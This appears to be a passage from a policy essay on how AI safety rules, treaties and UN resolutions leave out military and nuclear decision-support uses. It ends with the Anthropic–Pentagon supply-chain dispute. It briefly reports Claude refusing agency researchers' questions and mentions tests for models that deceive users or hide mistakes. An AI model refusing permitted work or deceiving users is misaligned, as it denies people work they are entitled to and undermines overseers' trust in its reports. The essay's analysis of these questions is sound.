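After a 2023 summit in Britain, governments backed a series of scientific reports on the risks of AI. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered general-purpose AI, systems that can do a wide range of tasks. It noted that armed forces also use narrow AI, for instance in autonomous weapons, and left such topics to "other fora".

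In 2024 this was a reasonable division of labour, because diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for ten years and chatbot specialists had little to add about how a drone recognises a tank. It makes much less sense now that armies use chatbots too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, still concentrates on general-purpose AI. That category includes the chatbot from the ship incident, regardless of who uses it, but not the image-recognition software with which Project Maven began.

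In May 2026 more than 100 people met to discuss what safety researchers should work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which resulted from the meeting, covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and excludes policy research. Its scope includes methods for catching facts that a model has invented, but probably not a study of how a military command should label reports that AI helped to write. Such a study might do more to prevent another false report like the one about the ship.

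Some AI safety funding has gone to work that defines the risks more broadly. The Future of Life Institute funded the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops that more than 300 people attended. It lists military decision support and "nuclear-adjacent systems" among the high-risk uses of AI, along with cyber operations and the design of biological agents. For all of these uses, the federation, a think tank with no power to impose rules, recommends stricter approval as the risk rises, independent review, audit logs, and tests of how people behave when they use the system. These measures are meant for failures like the Minab strike and the false cargo report.

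National institutes have more access to models, and their priorities are closer to the critics' description. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and said the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory. The American equivalent, which also dropped "safety" from its name that year, has a similar list. Both lists cover what a hostile user could do with a model, but not mistakes by the country's own armed forces. The institutes may study those mistakes in secret, but it is awkward for an institute to inspect a defence ministry it depends on as a partner.

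### Military exclusions written by governments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so France, the only member with nuclear weapons, decides for itself how its nuclear forces use AI.

The exclusion covers an army's use of AI, but a company that sells the same chatbot to hospitals and to an army must still make sure the product meets the Act's requirements. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess what the Act calls systemic risks, which include loss of control and help with building nuclear weapons. A French intelligence analyst might therefore use a model that its maker had tested under the Act. But nobody would have had to test it for the analyst's job,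 which is the kind of testing Khlaaf and West would want.

The reason for the exclusion was national sovereignty, and Europe's governments would have wanted it even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

A Russian draft resolution on AI also leaves out military uses, and a focus on superintelligence is unlikely to be the reason. A UN committee approved the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over Western opposition. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing nations, and explicitly excludes military applications. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) also says the draft concerns non-military uses.

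### What "nuclear" means to the laboratories

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These usually mention nuclear weapons together with chemical, biological and radiological ones. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Google DeepMind asked a similar question about groups without large resources. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from one of its main categories to a list of subjects for further research.

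"Nuclear" in these documents therefore refers to the risk of an outsider getting a bomb. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so a model that misled American warning officers could pass all these tests.

In 2025 Anthropic announced a tool it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads. The tool scans conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and flags suspicious questions about nuclear technology. In early tests it sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly. The tool is useful for keeping nuclear knowledge from would-be bomb makers, but the agency was not asking the company to examine how the American government uses AI.

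There are good reasons for the narrow meaning. A company can refuse to help a stranger, but it may not be able to see what a customer does on a classified network. Its staff also know little about nuclear command and control (NC3), most of which is secret. Still, Payne ran his war games on commercial models without secret data, and found that a deadline could make one of them much more likely to use nuclear weapons. A laboratory could test the more likely case, in which an officer asks for options during a crisis, and publish the results before selling the model to an army.

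The tests for loss of control might also help a little, because a model that hides its mistakes or deceives its user would be dangerous in a command post as well as in a laboratory. However, a model that reports the wrong cargo by mistake would still pass these tests.

### What the nuclear promises forbid

Governments have made separate promises about AI and nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Peru on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month the US Congress passed its annual defence act. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the requirement that a person act before a president's decision to use nuclear weapons is carried out.

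France and Britain have a broader policy of keeping people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States had used almost the same words in its 2022 nuclear policy, so it promised less in its statement with China than it had already promised on its own.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, and urges nuclear states to publish policies under which those systems could never initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

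| Commitment | What people must control | Are warning, analysis and advice covered? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out a president's decision | Only the checks on an order | Policy in a statute |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes, if "critical" | National policy |
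| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems | Yes, inside NC3 | Not binding |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Military decisions, especially major actions | No | No published text |

Suppose a warning officer passes on an AI tool's summary that wrongly reports an attack, and the president reads it and orders a strike. This would violate neither the statement with China nor section 1638, because a person made the decision and people carried it out. The French and British formula comes closer to covering this case, because the summary informed the decision. But an officer was involved throughout, and each government judges for itself which actions are critical. Under the UN resolution, one could argue that the officer had no real oversight of the tool, but that argument is weaker if the tool belonged to an ordinary intelligence office outside NC3.

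This kind of use is plausible. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a July 2026 speech published by the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball quoted the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data.

A ban on AI in all warning and analysis would be hard to defend, because no state could verify it without inspectors in its rivals' command posts, and it would rule out improvements that might reduce false alarms. It might work better to require staff to label every assessment that AI helped to produce, and leaders not to treat an attack as confirmed without evidence from a source that uses different data. None of the commitments in the table includes such a rule.

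### Who voted against the UN resolution

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

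These votes do not show support for automated launches. The resolution takes note of the American, Chinese, French and British promises, but none of those four governments voted for it. They may have disliked other parts of the text, such as the opening claim that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, or the request to publish doctrine about secret systems.

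The United States did explain its vote that autumn against a wider UN resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The wider resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it, so Britain and France were evidently willing to discuss military AI in general.

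India has since taken a position close to the US-China statement. Its delegate told the UN in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command raises real questions and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the US-China statement, India's did not address AI that advises the people making that decision.

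### A failed conference and slower talks

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 seems a natural place for such rules. Its members review it about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so one government can block it. The 2026 conference ended in May without agreement, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no common text on AI or any other subject.

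Even a successful conference would have had limited reach, because the treaty has no provisions on AI and recognises only five nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In October a UN committee backed a Japanese-led resolution that mentioned the conference's failure and called on the nuclear states to meet their disarmament obligations. It passed by 150 votes to seven, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those against. The United States and France abstained. The resolution concerned disarmament in general, so the votes are weak evidence of what each government would accept on AI.

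Other talks cover more of military AI but commit governments to less. In June 2026 UN members and nongovernmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss it, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The meeting was an "informal exchange" of views. That summer the UN's disarmament research institute also opened a centre on AI and security. *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that all five recognised nuclear powers helped pay for it, although four of them had voted against resolution 80/23. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, pointed to AI "creeping" into early warning, reconnaissance and information gathering, uses that the promises about launch decisions don't cover. The centre plans voluntary guidelines for companies.

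The 2024 safety report had left autonomous weapons to "other fora", which produced little. A week-long conference in November 2026 ended with a pledge to keep discussing possible rules for another two years. About 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Even a full ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered decision-support systems like Maven.

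### Do the autumn 2026 measures reach the Pentagon?

In late September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The channel could help with a military error only after somebody has recognised it. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship and then found that the report was false, officials could have used the channel to explain this to Beijing before it responded, but the channel would not have made them check the report sooner. Neither government has announced that its armed forces must report their own mistakes.

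Days later, on September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term is a poor guide to what anyone is regulating. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The promises are voluntary and come from the companies. An auditor might examine how OpenAI contains its agents but would have no role in a military intelligence office. The next day, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story (Frudd, 2026).

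Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The main evidence of what they agreed about military AI is a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

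This appears broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported Xi saying only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

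It's also unclear what counts as "major". Boarding a merchant ship might not, although the boarding in the spring would have satisfied the rule anyway because people were involved at every step. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and should develop those first.

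Trump doesn't seem to want binding international rules. At the same summit, he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

#### The bills in Congress

The proposals to halt AI development or require a shutdown switch target the companies that build the most powerful models. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, she described the task as reining in "frontier AI labs". Such a law would affect the Pentagon indirectly, by delaying the next models it could buy. Whether it bound the Pentagon itself would depend on the wording, because American courts usually presume that a law regulating a "person" doesn't apply to the federal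 government unless Congress makes that clear. A shutdown law could therefore apply to OpenAI but not to a copy of its model that the military runs on its own computers. Anyone who fears a loss of control has a reason to want the law to cover the armed forces too.

Other bills cover the armed forces. Senator Slotkin's would ban the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not restrict AI that gives advice. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on military AI. Frudd describes them as attempts to preserve human accountability and judgement, and to protect people's own skills, as the military adopts AI. An analyst who could still read a cargo manifest without help would be a safeguard. Neither of Kelly's bills had passed by late November.

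### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With so few rules for the armed forces, companies can still set limits in their contracts. Anthropic tried this, and the government punished it.

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that defence and security agencies had used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, planning operations and cyber operations. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first company to put a leading model on the government's classified networks, and in 2025 it was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

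The dispute began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It said today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and he formally did so on March 3 under two laws.

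Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California found that the first was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the appeals court accepted that the first law required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. It held that the second law required only a reasonable belief that the product was a risk. As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The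 Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Both sides were concerned about reliability, but Anthropic feared that the model would make mistakes when following instructions, while the Pentagon feared that it wouldn't follow them. The Pentagon's concern is understandable, since no commander wants a supplier's terms of use to interrupt a battle, and many people would rather leave such choices to an elected government than to a company. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another supplier. The supply chain risk designation went further by putting contractors who relied on Claude at legal risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

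Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons later. They also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Anthropic also asked the court to reconsider in October, saying that companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The challenge was still open in mid-November.

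The dispute is evidence against the claim that safety-minded companies care only about superintelligence, because it was about models that Anthropic was already selling. But Anthropic didn't ask to exclude intelligence analysis or operational planning, where people stay formally in charge, so its limits, like the governments' promises, didn't cover these uses.

The limits also did little to restrain the military. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including Google and xAI, to use their AI in classified systems. Unless its rivals also refuse, one company's refusal mostly changes whose software the armed forces use. Those rivals will have less reason to refuse if the appeals court's decision stands.
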